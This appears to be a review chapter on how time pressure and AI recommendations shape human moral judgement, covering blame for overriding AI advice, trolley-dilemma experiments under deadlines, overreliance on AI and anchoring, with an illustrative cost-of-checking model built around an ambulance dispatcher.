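Köbis and colleagues found a larger effect in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, which two of the researchers discuss in *Tempted to cheat?*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In one task, participants rolled a die and received more money for reporting a higher number. Only about 5% cheated when they reported the number themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, over 80% cheated if they could give it a vague goal such as maximising profit, and about 25% cheated if they had to write explicit rules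 for it. People who chose to delegate cheated about as much as people who had to, so the effect doesn't seem to come from dishonest people choosing the machine.

The participants knew what honesty required and could make money by cheating, whereas the dispatcher doesn't know which patient should come first and gains nothing either way. The effect of vagueness may still carry over to her case, since people did more of what they would be ashamed of when they didn't have to state it explicitly. But the same researchers found no general eagerness to delegate. About 75% of people who had tried both delegating and doing the tasks themselves said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future.

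### Why overriding may be riskier than following

The dispatcher can't delegate her decision completely, because she has to approve or reject the recommendation. But the recommendation may affect how much blame she can expect. If she follows it and the outcome is bad, she can say that she did what the system advised. If she overrides it and the outcome is bad, she has to defend the choice alone, and the record will show that she was advised otherwise.

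Suppose she would get one unit of blame for following mistaken advice and two for a mistaken override, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that the system is wrong. Her expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units if she follows the advice and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units if she overrides it. She would therefore minimize her expected blame by following advice she believes is probably wrong. Overriding would reduce her expected blame only if she were more than two-thirds sure that the system was wrong. If both mistakes brought equal blame, the threshold would be one half.

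That calculation assumes that someone can establish afterwards which choice was mistaken. Nobody can establish whether the man's extra years should have counted. Still, whichever patient has to wait will probably die, and the family may ask for an explanation.

### Whether the asymmetry is real

The best evidence comes from hypothetical malpractice cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice. The AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated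 the study with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

Tacconelli and colleagues report that people judged accepting advice to give the standard dose as more reasonable than rejecting it, but saw no real difference between accepting and rejecting advice to give a nonstandard dose. A doctor who rejects nonstandard advice also returns to normal practice, which people may approve of for its own sake. That approval could make the asymmetry seem to disappear for unusual advice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's support.

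| Who judged | Standard dose, AI for it | Standard dose, AI against it | Nonstandard dose, AI for it | Nonstandard dose, AI against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

The published text gives 60.07 for the physicians' third rating, an obvious misprint. In all six comparisons, participants rated the doctor as more reasonable when the decision agreed with the AI's advice than when it went against it. Among US adults, the difference was 0.42 points for each dose. Among the Germans, it was statistically significant only for the standard dose when laypeople judged, and only for the nonstandard dose when physicians did. The asymmetry is modest, and on average participants thought that even the doctors who overruled the AI had acted reasonably. All the doctors had an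 AI system, so we can't tell from the ratings whether following it lowers blame or overriding it raises blame.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants saw radiologists as more culpable if they missed an abnormality that the AI had detected. That may be partly fair, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has ignored evidence. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to find radiologists liable if they had agreed with the AI than if they had disagreed. Telling jurors the AI's error rate also reduced perceived liability, so employers could reduce the pressure on staff by recording how often a system is wrong.

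The evidence that a machine makes a better scapegoat than a person is weaker. In an experiment by Feier and colleagues, 149 people chose whether their own puzzle answers or a delegate's would determine someone else's pay, and the person affected could reward or punish them. After a bad outcome, those who had used a machine received 4.4 units more than those who had relied on themselves, and those who had used a human delegate received 1.0 unit more. Only the first difference was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two differ from each other. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people followed or defied advice. Responsibility shifted slightly less to an AI adviser than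 to a human one, and punishment didn't depend on whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

Regret may depend on what colleagues do. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that going against the norm increased regret, but so did relying on AI rather than human advice. A dispatcher might therefore regret overriding the system more in a control room where everyone follows it than in one where colleagues often overrule it.

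None of these experiments compared people who had little time with people who had plenty. Hüholt and Szech gave everyone with a real choice the same 20 seconds, and Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that time pressure might change how people judge a doctor. A deadline could increase the asymmetry, because someone who overrides a system needs reasons and has little time to collect them. The asymmetry could also shrink if people forgive a hurried decision whichever option the person chose.

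## What hurry does to moral judgement without a machine

Experiments with simulated drone operators combine a hurried moral choice with a machine's recommendation, but the effect of hurry is easier to see in studies without a machine. Psychologists have mostly studied it with the trolley problem, a set of dilemmas from philosophy. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the "footbridge" version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the stranger, although both acts kill one person to save five.

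Psychologists call an answer utilitarian if it minimises total harm and deontological if it respects a rule against harming. The labels describe people's answers rather than their reasons. Someone who refuses to push the stranger may believe in a rule against killing, or may only want to avoid causing a death.

### Greene's dual-process theory

The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the difference between the two versions with a dual-process theory, in which two kinds of thinking compete. The thought of pushing someone to their death sets off an automatic emotional reaction against it. Slower, deliberate reasoning favours pushing, because one death is better than five. Most people never overrule the strong emotional reaction in the footbridge case. Flipping a switch provokes much less emotion, so most people follow the reasoning.

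On this theory, people who approve of pushing the stranger must first overrule an emotional reaction, which takes time and effort. Hurry should therefore make people less willing to harm one person to save many, especially in "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge, where someone has to use physical force on the victim.

Greene's main evidence came from brain scans and from patients with damage to a brain area involved in emotion, who give more utilitarian answers than other people. An experiment he and his colleagues published in 2008 gave weaker support. They had 82 people judge dilemmas while watching for certain digits on the screen. The distraction slowed utilitarian answers by about three-quarters of a second but didn't make them less common. Krajbich and colleagues later warned that response times are poor evidence about how people think. Controlling how much time people have is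 a more direct test.

### Experiments that support the prediction

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, gave ten dilemmas to 67 psychology students in Basel. Half had at most 8 seconds to answer each question, and the other half had to wait three minutes first. In three of the dilemmas, someone had to use physical force on a victim as the means of saving others, for example by throwing a passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat. The hurried students answered "no" to these 52% of the time, compared with 31% for those who waited. On the other seven dilemmas, the groups didn't differ significantly. Suter and Hertwig then told 80 more students either to answer quickly or to take as long as they liked, and got nearly the same result, with 50% and 32%.

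Greene's theory predicts this pattern, but two details fit the theory less well. Tossing a coin would also produce about 50% "no" answers, so the hurried students may have been undecided rather than opposed to the harm. They said "no" only 21% of the time when the harm was a side effect, so they weren't guessing throughout, but they may have guessed when they were torn. Suter and Hertwig also had 34 students spend the three minutes on a distraction and then answer intuitively. These students said "no" 31% of the time, the same as those who had deliberated. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thinking continued during the distraction, but the first emotional reaction may instead have faded.

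Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, also found that people gave fewer utilitarian answers under a deadline, which averaged 4.4 seconds plus a two-second grace period. However, the theory failed to predict which of their 20 dilemmas would produce the most conflict. People answered quickly and mostly agreed on several dilemmas that involved deliberate physical harm, including the footbridge.

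### Experiments that do not

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, ran a much larger test with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had 35 seconds to answer each of four dilemmas, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The dilemmas were the switch, the footbridge, one about diverting deadly fumes from three hospital patients to one, and one about throwing a dying man out of a sinking lifeboat.

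| Dilemma | Utilitarian answers within 35 seconds | Utilitarian answers after 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| All four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. Utilitarian answers to the footbridge dilemma rose by ten percentage points, where Greene's theory predicts a clear fall, and the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also rose for the switch dilemma. Only the lifeboat result went in the predicted direction, and the evidence for it is borderline.

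Careless answering could explain one of these rises but not both. If 29% of the hurried people had answered the footbridge question by tossing a coin, utilitarian answers would have risen from 15% to 25%. If the same share had tossed a coin on the switch question, utilitarian answers would have fallen from 59% to about 56%, but they rose to 66%.

Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, also found that people gave more utilitarian answers when hurried. They read a version of the switch dilemma aloud to 119 female students in Japan, who then had five seconds to mark an answer. Under that limit, 52.9% said they would pull the lever. The figure fell to 43.7% when they answered again without a time limit, and to 37.0% after about five minutes of discussion in small groups.

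Everyone answered in the same order, so something other than extra time may have caused the fall. Between the first two answers, the students filled in a questionnaire about how far they agreed with statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person." Reading this could have made some of them less willing to pull the lever. Students who agreed more strongly with such statements were less likely to pull it, whereas agreement with statements about rights and dignity didn't consistently predict their answers. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore doubt that "deontological" is the right word for refusing. They suggest that thinking for longer gave the students time to notice the burden of having decided.

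Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues (2024) found no effect of time pressure on choices in their Padua study, *Pulling the lever in a hurry*. They gave 60 life-and-death dilemmas to 53 students, 25 of whom had 8 seconds to read the proposed action and decide. The hurried students gave utilitarian answers to 71% of the dilemmas resembling the switch case, compared with 68% for the other students. Both groups did so for 22% of the dilemmas resembling the footbridge case. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

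Rehren (2024) provides the best overall estimate in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, which combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies limited people's thinking by hurrying, distracting or tiring them, or encouraged it by giving them time or asking them to reflect. On average, people who could think more gave slightly more utilitarian answers, but the difference of 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12) just missed statistical significance. For a dilemma that divides people evenly, that is a difference of two or three percentage points. Analysed separately, the studies that only restricted time showed no significant effect either.

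Even this small average may be too high. Rehren found hardly any small published studies with results against Greene's theory. Chance should have produced some, so researchers or journals had probably left them unpublished. One standard correction for the missing studies lowered the average to −0.02. Another lowered it to −0.11, but that method tends to overcorrect.

### Why the results conflict

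The deadlines in these experiments limited different things. Suter and Hertwig let students read each dilemma before the clock started. The students read for about 27 seconds, then answered in less than 3 of the 8 seconds allowed. Cummins and Cummins object that the students could have been deciding while they read, in which case the deadline took away little thinking time. In their own experiment, the text scrolled at a fixed speed. The 35 seconds that Tinghög and colleagues allowed seem to have covered both reading and deciding, so slow readers were under heavy pressure while fast readers had time to spare. Tinghög and colleagues did check that a deadline made people answer a simple probability puzzle more intuitively, but in a separate session with a 7-second limit.

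The unhurried groups differed just as much. The Basel group had to wait three minutes before answering, while the Padua group could answer when they liked and took about ten seconds on average. The hurried and unhurried groups in Padua therefore differed by only about four seconds of thought.

The choice of dilemmas matters too. If Tinghög and colleagues had used only the footbridge, they would have concluded that hurry makes people more utilitarian, and if they had used only the lifeboat, they would have concluded the opposite. The lifeboat was also one of the three dilemmas behind the positive result in Basel. Rehren found that results varied much more within studies than between them, as we would expect if the details of a dilemma make a difference. But the distinction that Greene's theory relies on did not explain the variation. Studies that used only personal dilemmas had an average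 effect of just 0.03.

Missed deadlines can also distort a comparison, because people who run out of time leave no answer, and they may be the ones who found the dilemma hardest. This hardly mattered in Basel, where only three students missed a dilemma. In the larger experiment, judging from the published percentages, about 20 of the 543 hurried people failed to answer each question. Even if all of them had rejected the utilitarian option, the hurried group would still have been more utilitarian in the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues report discarding about 23% of trials because answers were missing or impossibly fast. That figure probably includes the 15 practice-like dilemmas per person that they never meant to analyse, because their statistics show that they analysed more than 3,000 of the 3,180 life-and-death choices.

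Finally, hurried people may say "no" because it is easier. In most of these experiments "yes" was the utilitarian answer, so a habit of saying "no" under pressure would look like respect for a rule. Cummins and Cummins tested this by asking some participants whether it was appropriate to take the action and others whether it was appropriate to refuse. A deadline reduced utilitarian answers with both wordings. This rules out a preference for the word "no" as the explanation in their experiment, but not a preference for doing nothing, since the utilitarian option meant acting in both cases.

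### Fast intuitions about consequences

A rival explanation is that the thought of saving five people is as quick and intuitive as the horror of killing one. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this in *The intuitive greater good* (2019) by asking people for two answers to each dilemma. Participants gave the first under time pressure while holding something in memory, which left them little capacity to deliberate. They could then think for as long as they liked and answer again. When someone's final answer was utilitarian, their first usually had been too, so they hadn't needed time to overrule an opposite reaction. In *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys used the same method in seven studies of economic games and reached a similar conclusion about selfish and generous choices.

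If people have both intuitions, hurry won't always shift their judgements in the same direction. Each person will rely on whichever intuition is stronger in the case at hand, which may be the rule for one person and the number of lives for another. This explanation fits the mixed results better than Greene's original theory does, but it would fit almost any result. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure the strength of each intuition beforehand and use that to predict how hurry will change people's judgements.

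De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues more generally that researchers shouldn't assume that one type of answer can only come from deliberation. Greene largely accepts this in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), agreeing that the dilemmas don't involve a conflict between a fast process and a slow one. He still holds that emotional and rational processes produce the competing answers, and regards studies of patients with brain damage as the best evidence for this. He writes that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision". Even if the revised theory is correct about the brain, it is no longer a reason to expect hurried people to be less utilitarian.

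Deliberation can also strengthen people's respect for rules. Kara-Yakoubian's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (2025) describes research in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral norms, but no more sensitive to consequences.

All these dilemmas are about whether to harm one person for the sake of others, which is only part of morality, and even of utilitarianism. Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019), in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, found that encouraging people to rely on intuition made them less willing to accept such harm. It did not reduce their support for caring about everyone's welfare equally, which is the other part of utilitarianism. The dispatcher with two patients and one ambulance doesn't have to use either patient as a means of saving the other. Even if hurry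 did make people more reluctant to harm one person to save others, it might not affect which patient she chooses.

### Punishing wrongdoers and helping strangers

Experiments on punishment give somewhat more consistent results. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can earn more by exploiting the other. In the first of three experiments, 206 people played 20 rounds against different partners, half of whom exploited them if they cooperated. Participants learned afterwards that the partners were computer programs. After each round, participants could give up some of their own money to reduce their partner's.

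Philippsen and colleagues studied "moral punishment", in which a player who has cooperated punishes a partner who has not. They used a statistical model to separate this from a general tendency to punish anyone. Time pressure reduced moral punishment, and in the second experiment a pause to deliberate increased it. In the third, participants told to consider their own interests punished less than those told to consider fairness. The effect of extra time therefore depends on whether people use it to think about what is fair or about what they stand to lose.

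Time pressure makes people more willing to help in some experiments and less willing in others. In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) presented 150 students in China with 30 imagined everyday emergencies and asked whether they would interrupt an important task to help someone in danger. Students chose to help 34% of the time with no time limit, 62% with 3 seconds to decide, and 69% with 1.9 seconds.

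In a second experiment with 120 students, Zhang and Huang gave the person in danger the name of a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger. With no time limit, students chose to help strangers 19% of the time, acquaintances 62% and friends 91%. Under the shortest limit, these figures rose to 35%, 75% and 98%. Closeness to the person affected the choices far more than time did. The smaller rise for friends is unsurprising, since 91% left little room for an increase.

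These effects are big, but they may be weak evidence about helping. Each of the two options was about 20 to 30 words long, and nobody can read both in 1.9 seconds. The same key always meant "help", so students could press it without reading, perhaps because helping sounds like the right answer. Zhang and Huang don't say how they counted choices that came too late. The effect size they report for the first experiment (0.342) also doesn't match their test result, which implies about 0.70. Above all, the students gave up nothing by choosing to help.

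The effect was no longer significant when helping cost real money. Tinghög and colleagues also let participants keep a small sum or give it to a charity such as UNICEF, and participants knew that one of their paid decisions would count. People with 7 seconds to decide gave the money away 44.1% of the time, compared with 46.3% for people who had to wait 7 seconds.

### Hurrying past someone in need

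In all these experiments, the researchers presented participants with a moral question, but outside the laboratory people first have to notice that there is one. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) studied this in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* with 40 students training for the ministry at Princeton. Each student had to walk to another building to give a short talk, and half were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan. The researchers told some students that they were already late, some to go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

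Five of the eight students with time to spare offered some help, compared with 10 of the 22 who were on time and one of the 10 who were late. Preparing to talk about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. The groups were very small, but if the six helpers among the 18 unhurried and late students had been distributed at random, five or more would have been in the unhurried group only about 3% of the time.

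Some of the students who walked past said afterwards that they hadn't seen the scene as calling for a moral decision. Darley and Batson inferred that hurry can narrow people's attention so much that they don't see a moral question. But others arrived looking anxious, which suggests they had noticed the man and felt torn between helping him and keeping someone waiting. In a follow-up with 40 students in 1978, Batson and colleagues found that hurry mainly reduced helping when students believed the researchers badly needed their results. This supports the original finding that hurried people help less, but makes inattention less likely to be the main reason. The evidence that hurry keeps people from noticing moral questions is suggestive at best, since it rests on what a few people said about their own thoughts.

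The seminary students also had a different kind of deadline from everyone else. Nobody limited the time they had to decide about the man, but stopping would make them later for something else. The dispatcher has limited time to decide as the ambulance approaches the junction. If her employer also expected her to close a certain number of calls per hour, she would face the students' kind of deadline too, because thinking about one patient would put her behind on the next.

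### When a changed answer is a worse one

The dilemma experiments suggest that hurry does not reliably make people more or less utilitarian. It can change answers to a particular dilemma by ten percentage points or more, but nobody can yet predict the direction. The evidence for an effect on punishment is more promising, because two experiments changed the available time in opposite ways and found opposite results, though the same research group ran both, using the same game. Hurry seems most likely to reduce real help when people are already late for something that matters to them, though the experiments on this were small.

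None of this shows that hurried people judge worse. If a deadline turns someone against pushing the stranger, a utilitarian will think the deadline did harm, and someone who believes in a strict rule against killing will think it did good. The experiments can't show which of them is right. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, an article on a website about utilitarianism, likewise concludes that the science of morality cannot show that the theory is correct, though it may cast doubt on some intuitions that people use against it.

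One could instead compare a person's hurried answer with the answer they give after thinking it over. This is often reasonable, but it assumes that people use the extra time to consider good reasons rather than to find excuses. Some of the Japanese students may have used it to worry about blame, and the players who thought about their own interests became less willing to punish someone who had cheated them.

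Some hurried answers are still plainly worse, because the person misread the dilemma and answered a different question, or guessed instead of making a judgement. If the dispatcher thinks the younger patient should come first but misreads the two ages and sends the ambulance to the woman, the dispatcher has failed by her own standard. We can say this without settling whose life should come first.

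## When accepting a suggestion costs less than checking it

The people in the trolley experiments had to come up with an answer themselves, however little time they had, whereas the dispatcher can accept the recommendation on her screen with a click. Before she decides who gets the ambulance, she therefore has to decide how long to spend checking the recommendation, and sometimes it is sensible not to check it at all.

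### A model of checking

The following model and its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a recommendation is wrong with probability p, and accepting a wrong one causes harm L. If p is 0.1 and L is 100 units, a reviewer who accepts every recommendation unchecked causes an average of pL = 10 units of harm per recommendation.

If the recommendation contains an error, a reviewer who checks for t seconds has a chance of 1 − e^(−t/τ) of finding it and avoiding the harm, where τ (tau) measures how hard the error is to find. Her chance is 63% after τ seconds and 86% after twice as long. The second τ seconds add less because she has probably found the error already.

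Each second of checking also costs something. The model counts the reviewer's effort as c per second and the cost of delay as k per second. Checking for t seconds is therefore worth

pL(1 − e^(−t/τ)) − (c + k)t

She should continue as long as the next second prevents more harm than it costs. Another second is worth pL/τ at the start and less as she goes on. It stops being worth its cost of c + k at the best checking time:

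t = τ ln(pL / (τ(c + k)))

If pL/τ is at most c + k, even the first second of checking loses more than it gains, so she does best to accept the suggestion at once.

### How difficulty and urgency interact

In the easy case, the system has overlooked a line in the call notes, and τ is 60 seconds. In the hard case, the system has ranked the patients in a way the reviewer would reject if she thought it through, and τ is 240 seconds. "Wrong" in the hard case means wrong by her own considered standard. In both cases, p = 0.1, L = 100 and c = 0.02.

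| Case | Cost of delay k | Time limit | Best checking time | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.01 | None | 103 seconds | 82% |
| Hard | 0.01 | None | 79 seconds | 28% |
| Easy | 0.05 | None | 52 seconds | 58% |
| Hard | 0.05 | None | 0 seconds | 0% |
| Easy | 0.01 | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 28% |
| Hard | 0.01 | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 8% |

When delay becomes more costly, the reviewer halves her check of the easy case and stops checking the hard one. As long as she checks at all, she misses a share τ(c + k)/(pL) of the errors. Raising k from 0.01 to 0.02 increases that share from 18% to 24% in the easy case and from 72% to 96% in the hard one. The share rises four times as much in the hard case because τ is four times as large. The hard case stops being worth checking once k passes about 0.022, and the easy one once k reaches about 0.147.

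A fixed deadline produces the opposite pattern. The 20-second limit increases the share of missed errors by 54 percentage points in the easy case but by only 20 in the hard one, where the reviewer would have missed most of them even without the limit. Moral difficulty could therefore appear to make people less vulnerable to hurry in an experiment with a deadline and more vulnerable in one that charges for every second, even if people weigh costs the same way in both.

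A short check doesn't show that a case was easy. With k at 0.01, the best checking time rises with difficulty until τ is about 123 seconds, then falls, reaching zero when τ is about 333. The theory of effort that David and colleagues review predicts the same rise and fall. The 79-second check of the hard case prevents 2.8 units of harm but takes time that the reviewer values at 2.4, so by her own reckoning she loses little if she skips it.

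### Who pays for the delay and who bears the harm

Accepting a suggestion immediately can be right. Suppose a doctor is treating a patient who is bleeding heavily, and a system recommends a drug. Each second of delay causes the patient 0.05 units of harm, and finding an error would take as long as in the hard case. The first second of checking prevents 10/240, or about 0.042, units of harm on average, so waiting does the patient more harm than checking is likely to prevent, even if we ignore the doctor's effort. Since both the delay and a wrong drug would harm the same person, the patient has good reason to want the doctor to accept quickly.

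An official who reviews recommendations to stop people's benefits may have the same k for a different reason. If payments continue during the review, a longer check doesn't harm the claimant, but a quota can penalize the official for each second spent. With k at 0.05, it suits the official to accept the recommendation in the hard case at once, while the claimant bears the whole risk. Without the quota, k would be zero, and the official would spend 176 seconds on the hard case and catch 52% of the errors.

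Removing the quota may not be enough, because the official doesn't bear L. Suppose wrongly stopping a benefit does the claimant 100 units of harm, but the official gives this only as much weight as 20 units of harm to themselves. Then even with k at zero, the official spends only 31 seconds on the easy case and none on the hard case.

The doctor and the official would look identical in a log of response times, so to judge them we have to ask whom a delay would hurt. The answer isn't always simple, because missing a quota can harm other claimants who are waiting for money they need.

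### Evidence that people weigh these costs

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people compare the costs and benefits of doing a task properly with those of simply following the AI. On this account, overrelying on AI when checking costs too much is a strategic choice, though not necessarily a conscious one.

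In one experiment, participants were given mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Participants who saw only the suggestion followed wrong advice more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. For some participants, the AI also highlighted its route, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest, where tracing a highlighted route takes much less effort than solving the maze.

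People overrelied more when the AI described its route in words ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted the route. In the checking model, larger mazes and harder explanations increase τ. Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the cost of a mistake by paying either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. The higher payment, which corresponds to a larger L, reduced overreliance, as the model predicts.

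These results help explain why many earlier studies found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that checking the explanation in those studies took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone estimating a meal's calories from a photograph gains little from an AI's list of the calories in each ingredient, because they would have to check each item too.

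The results of the maze experiments fit the model well, but the experiments did not vary the consequences of delay. Errors were also unusually clear, because a wrong route went through a wall. In a small exploratory study, the part of a wrong route beyond the wall appeared in blue, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version followed the wrong advice. A dispatcher who disagrees with a ranking of patients has no such clear sign that the ranking is wrong.

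### Anchoring and insufficient adjustment

Another explanation of overreliance is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. In the classic demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the result. People then estimated the actual number, and their answers were biased towards the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start at the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

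In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues treat an AI recommendation as an anchor and expect people to stop adjusting away from it even earlier when they are hurried. Stopping early could be a mistake in reasoning or a sensible way to save time.

In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested whether anchoring and adjustment is sensible by penalising time and error separately. Participants predicted when a commuter would catch a bus. They lost either 0 or 30 points per second of thinking, and either 0 or 10 points per unit of error. They had no deadline, so the time penalty worked like k and the error penalty like L.

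Participants moved an estimated 51% of the way from their own first guess to the right answer when time was free, and 31% when they had to pay for it. In a second experiment, they first had to compare the bus's departure time with one the researchers supplied, and the figures were 37% and 28%. Charging for errors made people adjust more in both experiments.

The checking model predicts these directions, but the participants weren't simply maximising their points. Someone who loses points for taking time but not for being wrong should stop at once, yet such participants in the first experiment still moved about 20% of the way. They may have wanted to get the answer right for its own sake, which the model could only represent as a larger L.

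Experiments with time limits have given the theory less support. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four studies with 898 people and published their plans beforehand. Time pressure did not significantly strengthen anchoring in any of them, and the average correlation was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. They conclude that researchers should discard the current version of the theory.

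Two of the four studies are weaker tests because they didn't reliably produce anchoring. The fourth is a stronger test. Its 368 participants received another participant's supposed answer to questions such as the height of the tallest redwood, which is fairly similar to receiving advice. The answer had a large influence, but people who averaged 4 seconds per estimate were no more biased by it than people who averaged 10.

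These findings are compatible with those of Lieder and colleagues if extra time helps only people who have a way to use it. Someone who knows nothing about redwoods can't work out their height in ten seconds or ten minutes. In the checking model, τ is then so large that they would discover little in either time. The bus passengers' predictions, in contrast, depended on a timetable and examples that participants had studied. Röseler and colleagues also did not pay participants for accuracy. They object that the bus task differs so much from ordinary anchoring experiments that it is hard to tell whether its effects are anchoring.

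In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) hypothesised that more time reduces people's anchoring on AI advice, provided they know enough to reach a different answer. In their experiment, people rejected wrong advice more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10.

The dispatcher must send the ambulance to one patient or another, so she can't adjust her choice gradually as she could adjust the 60% estimate. Rastogi and colleagues model anchoring in choices between two options as too much weight on the AI's advice. They take the odds from the person's prior opinion, the evidence and the advice, raise each to a power that sets its weight, and multiply the results.

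Suppose that, given the system's record, its advice makes it three times as likely that the woman has the better chance of survival, while the call notes make it four times as likely that the man does. If the dispatcher had no opinion beforehand and weighs both correctly, the odds are 3 to 4 that the woman has the better chance, so the dispatcher should favour the man. If she gives the advice an exponent of 2, the odds become 9 to 4 in favour of the woman, and she follows the system even though she has read the notes. The checking model can't represent this error, because it assumes that anyone who finds contrary evidence weighs it correctly.

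### Evidence accumulation and a head start

Researchers have fitted evidence accumulation models to both moral and perceptual choices. In *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022) review the use of these models in safety-critical work such as air traffic control. In the version for two options, evidence moves a person from a starting point towards one of two thresholds, and the first threshold reached determines the choice. A hurried person sets the thresholds closer together than a cautious person does. A recommendation could move the starting point towards the recommended option's threshold, so that choosing it takes less evidence.

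A simple calculation shows why a head start matters more when the reviewer is in a hurry. Suppose the recommendation is wrong, and each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of moving her one step towards rejecting it and a 40% chance of moving her one step towards accepting it. The table shows how often she accepts the recommendation.

| Distance from the middle to each threshold | Starts in the middle | Starts two steps closer to accepting |
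|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2% | 4% |
| 4 steps | 16% | 42% |

The same head start raises a careful reviewer's error rate on wrong recommendations by 2 percentage points and a hurried reviewer's by 26. But it may still help the hurried reviewer overall, because she rejects far fewer correct recommendations. If 90% of recommendations are right and the evidence is equally informative whether they are right or wrong, the head start increases her share of correct decisions from 84% to 91%.

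The experiments differ on which part of the decision process a recommendation changes. *Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), a master's thesis with 74 participants, found that advice mainly shifted the starting point. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2023) found that people in a simulated air traffic control task treated the advice of a 95% reliable aid directly as evidence, but used a 75% reliable one more like an adviser.

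In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), participants judging X-rays set higher decision thresholds when they believed the advice came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Believing it came from an algorithm made them more cautious, but their starting preference for the suggestion didn't differ.

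*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 people that compared a design built around a recommendation with one built around hypotheses. The analysis used a related theory that separates how well people tell two situations apart from how much evidence they demand. People performed equally well with both designs, but with the recommendation they settled for less evidence and made a different mix of errors, a change that overall accuracy alone would not have shown. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

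These models also cast doubt on the assumption that τ stays the same when people hurry. In a simulated ship-spotting task that Boag and colleagues describe, people with tighter deadlines put more effort into processing information but processed it less accurately. If this also holds for checking recommendations, a hurried reviewer gets less from each second of checking than the checking model implies. However, most of the decisions Boag and colleagues review took about 2 to 10 seconds, and a moral choice that takes several minutes may not be a single accumulation of evidence.

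### What the checking model leaves out

A reviewer rarely knows p. If she believes it is 0.05 when it is 0.1, then with k at 0.01 she spends 61 seconds on the easy case instead of 103, and none on the hard one. She can also go wrong by relying on an average error rate. A system that is wrong in 10% of all cases may be wrong in 30% of unusual ones, which would justify spending 139 seconds on the hard case even with k at 0.05.

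Rastogi and colleagues propose giving people more time when the AI is less confident, which would help if its confidence is a good guide to p. They also showed how far people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy can be from its actual accuracy, by telling participants that their AI was 85% accurate and then showing them predictions that were right 58% of the time.

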